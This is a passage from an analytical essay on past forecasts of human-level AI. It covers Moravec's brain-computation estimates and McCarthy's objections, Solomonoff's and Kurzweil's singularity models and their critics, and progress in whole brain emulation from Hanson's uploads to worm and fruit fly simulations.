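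His other calculation covered the whole nervous system. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. That comes to 40 trillion changes per second, about a million times his figure for the PDP-10.

A million small computers at $1,000 each would have cost a billion dollars in 1976. Moravec expected the price to fall a thousandfold in ten years, to a million dollars. By his own chart, prices had been falling tenfold every five years, which would have brought the cost down only to $10 million, but he expected a boom in cheap microprocessors to speed up the decline. Two years later he was willing to suppose that machines as intelligent as people would begin to appear within ten years if software kept up, and that 15 years after that they would cost no more than a pocket calculator.

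### Why a thousandfold error seemed harmless

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that even if his estimate of the brain were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only about 20 years. Computing power that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in that time. If power doubles every *T* years, an error by a factor of *k* moves the date by *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) years. A tenfold error therefore moves it by 6.6 years if power doubles every two years, and by 3.3 years if it doubles annually.

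The arithmetic is right, but the date is much more sensitive to the other inputs. If 20 doublings remain and each takes two years instead of the expected one, the forecast will be 20 years too early. That is as large an effect as Moravec's thousandfold error about the brain.

Moravec's expected date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030 mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for an expensive machine. Between 1974 and the 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's power a hundredfold, which adds about 13 years at a two-year doubling time. Over the same period, he went from assuming a project costing a few billion dollars to assuming a computer costing $1,000. That price is lower by a factor of more than a million, which adds over 40 years at the same pace.

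In 2004, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec had estimated in *Mind Children* that a human-level machine would need this much power, and it arrived several years earlier and at a lower price than he had predicted. But roboticists could not use such machines. Seegrid, a robotics company that Moravec had co-founded, was building self-navigating vehicles whose onboard computers had about a ten-thousandth of that power.

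### Efficient programs instead of simulated neurons

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumed very efficient programs that would use a million instructions per second to do the combined work of about a thousand neurons. He said it was probably too low to simulate each neuron individually. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, and a real neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second, which leaves about one instruction per pulse. A forecaster who wanted to simulate every neuron would have to assume more computing power and predict a later date.

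He expected these programs to learn much of their behavior. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading print used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. At 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that Carnegie Mellon researchers demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers.

Moravec saw a parallel in biology. An insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome has a few billion bits, too few to specify each connection among 100 billion neurons. He inferred that the brain begins as largely regular structures, which learning then shapes by trimming neurons away.

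He also thought that learning would take more computing power than using what had been learned. Factories might train programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, then copy the results into every robot. But his date depends only on the power needed to run the finished program, a point that comes from a list of questions GPT-5.5 Pro drafted for the essayist Gwern in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026). The omission may matter less than it seems, because the largest supercomputers in 1998 were already about ten thousand times as powerful as a personal computer. On Moravec's assumptions, a machine powerful enough to train a humanlike program would probably exist by the time a $1,000 machine could run one.

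The robots Moravec described in 2000 had human-designed parts. Programmers would write an application for each job, and reinforcement would then choose among the alternatives they had supplied. Later robots would rehearse tasks in a simulated world that thousands of programmers had helped to build, and the most advanced would also have a reasoning program. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a new interview, reports that Moravec thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted but admits one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people coded for particular functions, and had not foreseen networks that develop their abilities from data.

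### Can the retina represent the whole brain?

Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The retina is useful for the calculation because its job is unusually simple and engineers already knew how to program it. Nobody could write down what most of the cortex computes, let alone count the instructions needed to reproduce it. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he admitted that most of the brain's workings were still a mystery.

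Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, which made his estimate for the brain a hundred times higher. By his figures, the retina's 100 million neurons do the work of 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, an average of ten each, while the brain's 100 billion neurons do the work of 10<sup>14</sup>, an average of 1,000 each. He justified the difference by saying that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger, but he gave no measurement showing that a neuron's computing power grows in proportion to its size.

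If Moravec had strictly counted neurons, he would have estimated the brain at only 1,000 retinas, or 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second. He says he counted neurons for *Mind Children* and got ten times that figure, but he does not explain the difference in his 2004 account.

The true figure could also be higher than 10<sup>14</sup>. A program that detects edges might reproduce only the part of the retina's work that engineers understood, and the cortex may do things that are much harder to program. The extrapolation could therefore be too high or too low, but Moravec defended it by arguing that even a large error would barely change the date.

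### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the field mainly lacked ideas. As Moravec remembered it, McCarthy wrote that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI, and joked that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

McCarthy was more guarded in his own notes on Moravec's 1976 essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the power Moravec was asking for. He thought the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

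Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued that if Moravec knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could demonstrate it slowly on a single picture. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine would need only about nine hours.

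This is a good argument against the claim that the solutions were already known. It is weaker against Moravec's other reason for wanting more computing power, that researchers need it to find solutions. He compared AI to flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but designing an aeroplane with a weak engine was "heartbreakingly difficult", whereas with enough power even a roof shingle would fly. Engineers could then refine their theory of lift by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. Similarly, faster computers would let researchers test many schemes that had been too slow to try, and keep those that worked. A program that takes two days to process one picture may be fast enough to demonstrate a finished idea, but it is too slow for a researcher who has to try hundreds of ideas on many pictures.

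McCarthy also objected to the suggestion that engineers use neural networks because animals do. Evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, he argued, so engineers may be able to find a better one than a nervous system. He admitted that he might have misread Moravec, who was perhaps only comparing nerves with hormones. In any case, the objection is to copying the brain's design, and it doesn't affect Moravec's date, which used the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need.

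Moravec later argued that so many AI researchers had thought their computers were powerful enough because they judged them by arithmetic. People do arithmetic extremely badly, using tens of billions of neurons to handle about one digit per second. If a surgeon could rewire a brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second, it would calculate a million times faster than the early computers. Vision researchers did not make the same mistake, because a 1 MIPS machine took seconds just to scan an image and hours to analyse it. Moravec granted that progress in reasoning might be limited by a shortage of ideas rather than computing power, but he called that view "preposterous for sensing", since the eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

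## How did Ray Solomonoff and Ray Kurzweil get from brain-sized computers to a singularity?

Moravec calculated the year when a $1,000 computer would match a brain. He expected machines to keep improving themselves after that, but his date did not depend on it. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on how machines could learn general rules from data, built self-improvement into his forecast. In 1985 he described artificial researchers who speed up computer research until growth becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead extended a curve of computing power per dollar to 2045.

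### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history of AI into seven milestones, six of them still to come:

| Milestone | What happens | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI begins as a field at the Dartmouth summer workshop | 1956 |
| B | Someone finds a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
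| C | A machine can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine solves problems about as well as a person in several fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines match the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
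| G | Machines have many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck because few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, was drawing graduate students away from it. Early attempts at C had failed. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

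Solomonoff used the brain in this forecast almost entirely to estimate the cost of hardware. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that hardware with a brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985. He expected the cost to halve every four years, which brings it to about $300,000 by 2005. He did not plan to get the software from the brain. He thought "slavishly imitating" human conscious thought was a poor approach, and he expected the general theory, once found, to explain the human mind better than any previous account.

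### How the growth becomes infinite

Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computing, so ten thousand copies of a milestone E machine would have about as much capacity as all of them. These machines would work on improving computers, which would also make the next machines cheaper. He assumed that once the artificial community was as large as the human one, costs would halve every two years instead of every four.

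Solomonoff's model has two variables, the size of the research community (*c*) and the computing power a dollar buys (*x*), which both start at 1. A constant, *R*, is the rate of spending on new machines. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys capacity equal to that of the whole original community.

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows at the rate of spending multiplied by what a dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. If *c* stayed at 1, *x* would have to double every four years, so *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

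To combine them, rewrite the second equation as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx* and divide it by the first, which gives d*x*/d*c* = *Ac*/*R*. Integrating from the starting point, where both quantities are 1, gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/(2*R*). Putting this back into the first equation gives:

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the square, once *c* is large, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2.

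Solomonoff put the time to infinity at 4.62 years for a spending rate of *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity by only 17 years. Integrating the equation directly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are slightly too high.

Solomonoff then estimated when the infinity would come. Ten thousand brain-sized machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985. If the price of computing halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, and the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would buy a tenth of that capacity each year at 2025 prices, so *R* = 0.1 and the infinity would come about eleven years later, in 2036.

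### Where the model breaks down

Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, lasers and computers in a single year.

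Solomonoff's hundredfold figure depends on the part of the curve he had most reason to distrust. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold. It then grows tenfold again in about one year, reaching a hundred times its original size only six weeks before the curve goes to infinity.

The result depends on the second equation. If the price of computing kept halving every four years regardless of the number of researchers, the community would be only 4.3 times its original size after eleven years and would never become infinite. Solomonoff identified the continued fall in cost as the critical part of his model. Costs had kept falling only because engineers switched to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

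He said less about whether more researchers would shorten the halving time. If each halving takes twice as much research as the last, the second equation becomes d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*, and growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. With *R* = 0.1, the community eventually doubles about every five years, which is fast but not explosive.

Something like this may have happened in the chip industry. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better chips, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time for each doubling has stayed roughly constant. Naam also calculated what would happen if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of that intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as its makers would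 improve itself by 40 per cent, its successor would manage 19 per cent, and all the improvements would together amount to one doubling. The Intel example is better evidence, because Naam took the square from computational chemistry and had no measurement of how hard it is to design a mind.

In an afterword, Solomonoff corrected two of his estimates. Brain-sized hardware might cost three to ten times as much as he had said, which would add 6 to 13 years. But he had probably overestimated the hardware needed to match the community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other. He expected the two errors to partly offset each other.

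Slow progress on software could still delay the later milestones. If milestone B took 25 years, the upper end of Solomonoff's likely range, milestone F would come around 2030, however cheap the hardware was by 2025.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from the idea that progress is exponential because each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, doubled every two years from then until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth because the rate of growth was itself growing exponentially.

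On this view, Moore's law described only the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and another takes over. Kurzweil expected flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

Kurzweil applied the law far beyond computers. In Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Steady doubling gives about 15,000.) His evidence was fifteen lists of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. He argued that so many lists could not all reflect one person's choices. But everyone who compiled them lived in modern times,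 and people divide the recent past more finely. Kurzweil's chart, for example, lists the computer and the personal computer as separate events but gives reptiles one entry. The data on computer prices are much stronger evidence, but they cover only computers.

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains the mathematics. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. If the money and equipment devoted to computing also grow exponentially, knowledge grows as a double exponential.

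Kurzweil knew that knowledge would become infinite in a finite time under a slightly different assumption, that it grows at a rate proportional to its own square. It would then follow nearly the same equation as Solomonoff's community does once the community is large. Kurzweil rejected this case because matter and energy are finite and because the data fitted a double exponential. A double exponential also outgrows any finite supply, so the first reason is weak and his choice rests on the data.

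Kurzweil's singularity is a period when growth is finite but looks almost vertical. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he explained that he meant the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past, not a point of infinity.

Another difference is that artificial researchers bend the curve of progress upwards in Solomonoff's model, whereas self-improving machines keep progress on its existing trend in Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expected these machines to rewrite their own programs in faster and faster cycles, but he used this to answer the objection that progress would have to slow down once people could no longer keep up.

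The later data support only part of the law. Computing per dollar was still growing exponentially, but the growth rate had stopped rising. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. Doubling every year for 18 years would have given a factor of about 260,000. He now put the doubling time at sixteen months, up from the one year he had given in 2001 and 2005.

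### How he reached 2029

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections:

10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second.

By 2005 Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what every brain region does would take 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, about a hundred times Moravec's figure. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10<sup>19</sup>. On the appendix's curve, $1,000 buys the higher amount of computing power in the early 2030s, only eight or nine years after it buys the lower amount.

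Kurzweil's dates for the lower figure vary. In a Q&A on *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that $1,000 would buy it by 2020, while the appendix gives "around the year 2023". The 2001 version of the curve assumes that, from 2000 onwards, special circuits for neural networks calculate at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary processors. He estimated that this assumption brings the dates forward by up to six years.

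Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". For the software, he proposed reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail. At first they would cut frozen brains into thin slices, and by about 2030 they would send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries. They would build a working model of each region, extract the methods it uses, then improve those methods and combine them with existing AI techniques. They would not need to copy every connection, because regions contain a lot of repetition.

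Kurzweil's best example was Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, a program based on studies of particular types of neuron and their connections. It could locate and identify sounds in real time, and it had many of the properties of human hearing. By 2005, Kurzweil counted models of a couple dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He noted that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

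That left a few years to reach the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine would pass by 2029, and he repeated the date in 2005 and 2024. He also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that one would, under stricter rules than most versions of the test.

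The step from better scans to working software is the weakest in the argument. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Kurzweil never measured the speed of software progress in years or compared it with that of hardware. Understanding may not grow as fast as image resolution and database size.

In 2024 Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 but explained the software differently. He credited recent advances to better algorithms and large amounts of data, and described deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. Engineers had not built these systems from a region-by-region model of the brain. He was pleased that forecasters on the website Metaculus had come to agree with his date by May 2022, but their agreement is not evidence for the method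 he first used to reach it.

### Why 2045?

The later date comes from comparing machines with the whole human race. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation as follows. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second, and the world spends $10<sup>12</sup> a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore provide at least:

10<sup>17</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup>/10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second.

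Ten billion human brains, at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second each, come to the same total of 10<sup>26</sup>. Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because he thought the change would not yet be profound enough. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, so that the computers produced in a single year would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

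AI Impacts questions Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times humanity's computing power. Kurzweil gave no reason for preferring a billion to a thousand or a million, and it is unclear why a billion is right if machines with as much computing power as humanity do not transform the world. The calculation also compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains, though this matters less if computers last only a few years.

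The 2045 date is also sensitive to how quickly computing power per dollar doubles. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and 2045 would require one about every six months. With yearly doubling, the same threshold arrives in the early 2060s, and with a doubling every sixteen months, in the early 2070s. Kurzweil's questions and answers start from a higher figure, 10<sup>19</sup> for $1,000 by 2030, but yearly doubling would still take until about 2053. Even the appendix, which uses an accelerating curve, gives 10<sup>26</sup> for $1,000 around 2049. The 2045 date therefore depends on the second exponential, which was missing from Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2023.

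### Does complexity slow brain science down?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the 2045 date in *Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by 2045, but he expected it to slow down because of a "complexity brake": the further scientists go into a system like the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next advance.

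In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. But that essay already contains material for a reply, in its example of the human genome project. When the project began, critics said that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at existing speeds. The machines improved exponentially, and the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. Kurzweil expected brain research to speed up in the same way.

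The genome comparison works for scanning the brain, but less well for explaining it. Reading a genome is one task repeated billions of times with a clear end point, so faster machines directly speed it up. Explaining what a brain region does is a different problem for each region. Biologists who had the complete genome sequence still had to find out what most of it did, and neuroscientists with a complete map of the brain could be in the same position.

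Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome is too small to specify every connection, as Moravec had also noted. He estimated the genome at about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which left about 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design, "about the size of Microsoft Word". Experience then multiplies the brain's information more than ten-million-fold, and a machine could learn the same way.

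This is a reasonable argument that the brain does not contain trillions of separately designed parts, but it is weak evidence of how hard the brain is to understand. A very short program can print the digits of pi forever, but someone who saw only the digits might never work out the rule. The genome also produces a brain only inside a living cell, through chemistry and growth that the byte count leaves out, so anyone trying to work out the brain's methods from the genome would first have to understand how an embryo develops. And although 100 million bytes is a short file, there are 2<sup>800,000,000</sup> possible files of that length, and evolution took billions of years to find this one.

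Allen's brake is limited too, because it applies only to engineers who need to understand the brain. He needed a separate argument against the third route, building something equivalent from scratch. Solomonoff planned to take that route. Slow progress in neuroscience would barely affect his plan, but a long wait for a general theory would delay it.

### Aaronson's review

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) liked Kurzweil's ethics but rejected his optimism. He agreed that people should overcome disease and death if they can, and that machines should have rights if they ask for them with originality and wit. But he didn't share Kurzweil's view of history as steady progress with occasional interruptions. He saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" that war, stupidity or environmental collapse could reverse. He also thought progress in transport and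 energy had slowed.

Aaronson's main reason for not working on the singularity came from his own field. Theorists are used to problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, so they learn to look for an easier question that someone has to answer first. They also learn not to estimate how long the original problem will take. Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

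He also doubted Vinge's comparison, in which superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Above a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only more slowly. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but people could in principle follow its history in extreme slow motion. This shows that a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of such a mind's reasoning, but not that the person would understand it.

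One reader objected that Kurzweil was wrong to use the word "singularity" because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Aaronson defended Kurzweil, arguing that a literal singularity could follow if progress came in a series of exponential bursts whose durations shrank exponentially. Aaronson thought Kurzweil's mistake was to expect the trends to continue.

Yudkowsky replied under the same review that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that AI was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years off, and still looked that way when it was five years off. He also criticized Kurzweil's method, arguing that the timing of AI depended on fundamental research breakthroughs and that Moore's law could not predict when those would come.

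## How far have attempts to copy the brain come?

Kurzweil wanted scientists to learn how each brain region works so that engineers could improve on its methods. Whole brain emulation would skip that step, because a detailed enough copy should behave like the original even if nobody can explain how the original thinks. The standard roadmap is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2007 workshop.

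### Scan, interpret, simulate

The first stage is to scan a brain. Technicians would preserve it with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, probably with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 nanometres. In the second stage, software would interpret the images by tracing every neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses, and estimating each cell's type and how strongly it affects its neighbours. In the third stage, a computer would simulate the brain, updating the state of every part from moment to moment and supplying a virtual body and surroundings.

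Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it had none.

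The cost depends on how much detail the copy needs. A program that emulates an old computer keeps track of the bits in its memory and ignores the currents in its wires, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. The roadmap assumes that brains have a similar cut-off, below which the details stop mattering. If they have none, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The roadmap lists eleven possible levels, including these five:

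| Level | What the model tracks | Speed, FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes | Earliest year for a $1 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's pulses ("spikes") and synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,000,000 | 2044–2087 |
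| 10 | Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2111–2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants thought that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. The earlier year in each range assumes that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes 6.4 years, as for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could buy the same power 11 or 19 years sooner. (The roadmap's own inputs for level 4 multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not 10<sup>18</sup>, which would add about four to six years.)

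These dates cover hardware alone. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slower trend, only the billion-dollar project would have the hardware by then, in 2049.

The hardware for level 4 arrived in 2022, when the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, which cost about $600 million, became the first to pass 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the standard test. But nobody had a scanned human brain to run on it.

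### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, who attended the workshop, had already asked what would happen if emulation succeeded. He started from the possibility that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is one of the hardest problems people will ever face. If so, computers might match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think.

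Hanson compared uploading to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it uses. Similarly, a team could copy a mind without knowing why the brain as a whole is intelligent, if they had a good model of how each small part, such as a cell or synapse, responds to signals from the others.

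By this argument, copying a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it still requires a great deal of neuroscience. The team needs an accurate model of every kind of part and a way to read each part's state from a scan. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted the argument but similarly cautioned that researchers would need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and to check whether the copy worked.

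Hanson expected the largest economic effects to come from copying. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer thinks a copy of herself would have a life worth living if it could earn enough to pay for its computer. She could borrow the money, make the copy and let it repay the loan. The copy would need no childhood or training. If she kept doing this as long as new copies could cover their costs, wages for contract lawyers would fall close to the lowest wage she would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of the profession could end up being copies of her.

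Hanson thought uploads willing to copy themselves often would soon outnumber the rest, so evolution would again start to shape human values. He expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short. He also expected wages to fall while total wealth rose. He recommended accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay them.

In Hanson's example, some brain emulations might live in bodies 7 millimetres tall and think 260 times faster than people. The example assumed that a brain model needs only 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second. The roadmap's figures are a thousand times higher for level 4 and ten million times higher for level 5.

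The lawyer's story follows fairly directly if uploads are cheap to copy, but it also assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. If AI can already do a contract lawyer's work more cheaply, nobody will lend money to create another uploaded lawyer. AI has advanced much faster than emulation since 1994, so Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely.

### The worm whose wiring was not enough

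The roadmap found no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. The obvious candidate was *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists had published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons across printed microscope images with coloured pens. The connectome showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

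The diagram combined pieces of five worms, though later comparisons found that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 study, described a major gap in the diagram's coverage of the nerve cord along the belly and warned that wiring diagrams alone may not explain how a nervous system works.

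Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this directly. They used light to activate single neurons in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Of the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable connection. They then compared the responses with a computer model based on the wiring diagram. The model scored below 0 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than always guessing the average response.

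One problem is that a wiring diagram often does not show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. When the team fitted the model's connection strengths and signs to the measurements, agreement improved but remained poor. Another problem is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons do not touch. Mutant worms that lack much of this signalling matched the diagram somewhat better than normal worms did. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, so a model cannot treat them all as a slow background influence.

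Simulations of the worm therefore remain partial. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a virtual body that zigzags towards a chemical, as real worms do. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

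Another approach ignores the wiring and trains an artificial network on recordings of neural activity. One such project used data from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger, but simulations of it have been more successful. In 2019 the best attempt, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, simulated 20,089 neurons, and only in a brain at rest. In 2024 an international team published a connectome of a whole adult brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The version at the time contained 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

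In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of this map into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push it up or down, and it drifts back to rest when they stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and affects each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. By the model's equations, a resting neuron needs signals through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire, or through fewer if the signals keep arriving. The team took nearly every number from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength of the effect per synapse.

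The researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. The motor neuron fired in every run, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They also tested predictions on living flies. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to salt, but the model suggested that these neurons would discourage feeding. When the team switched them on with light, flies extended their mouthparts less often towards weak sugar solutions.

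Overall, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. That figure slightly overstates how well the model did, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a type of cell would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and most types did not. The model got 101 of these right, but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right. Without that experiment, the score falls to 84 per cent. This is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, though the team tested only feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already knew well.

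The simulation leaves out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, hunger and other internal states, and the drifting chemicals that caused trouble for simulations of the worm. Its connections never change, so it cannot learn. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibitory neurons have no background activity to suppress. The model therefore failed to predict that an inhibitory cell called Phantom triggers feeding.

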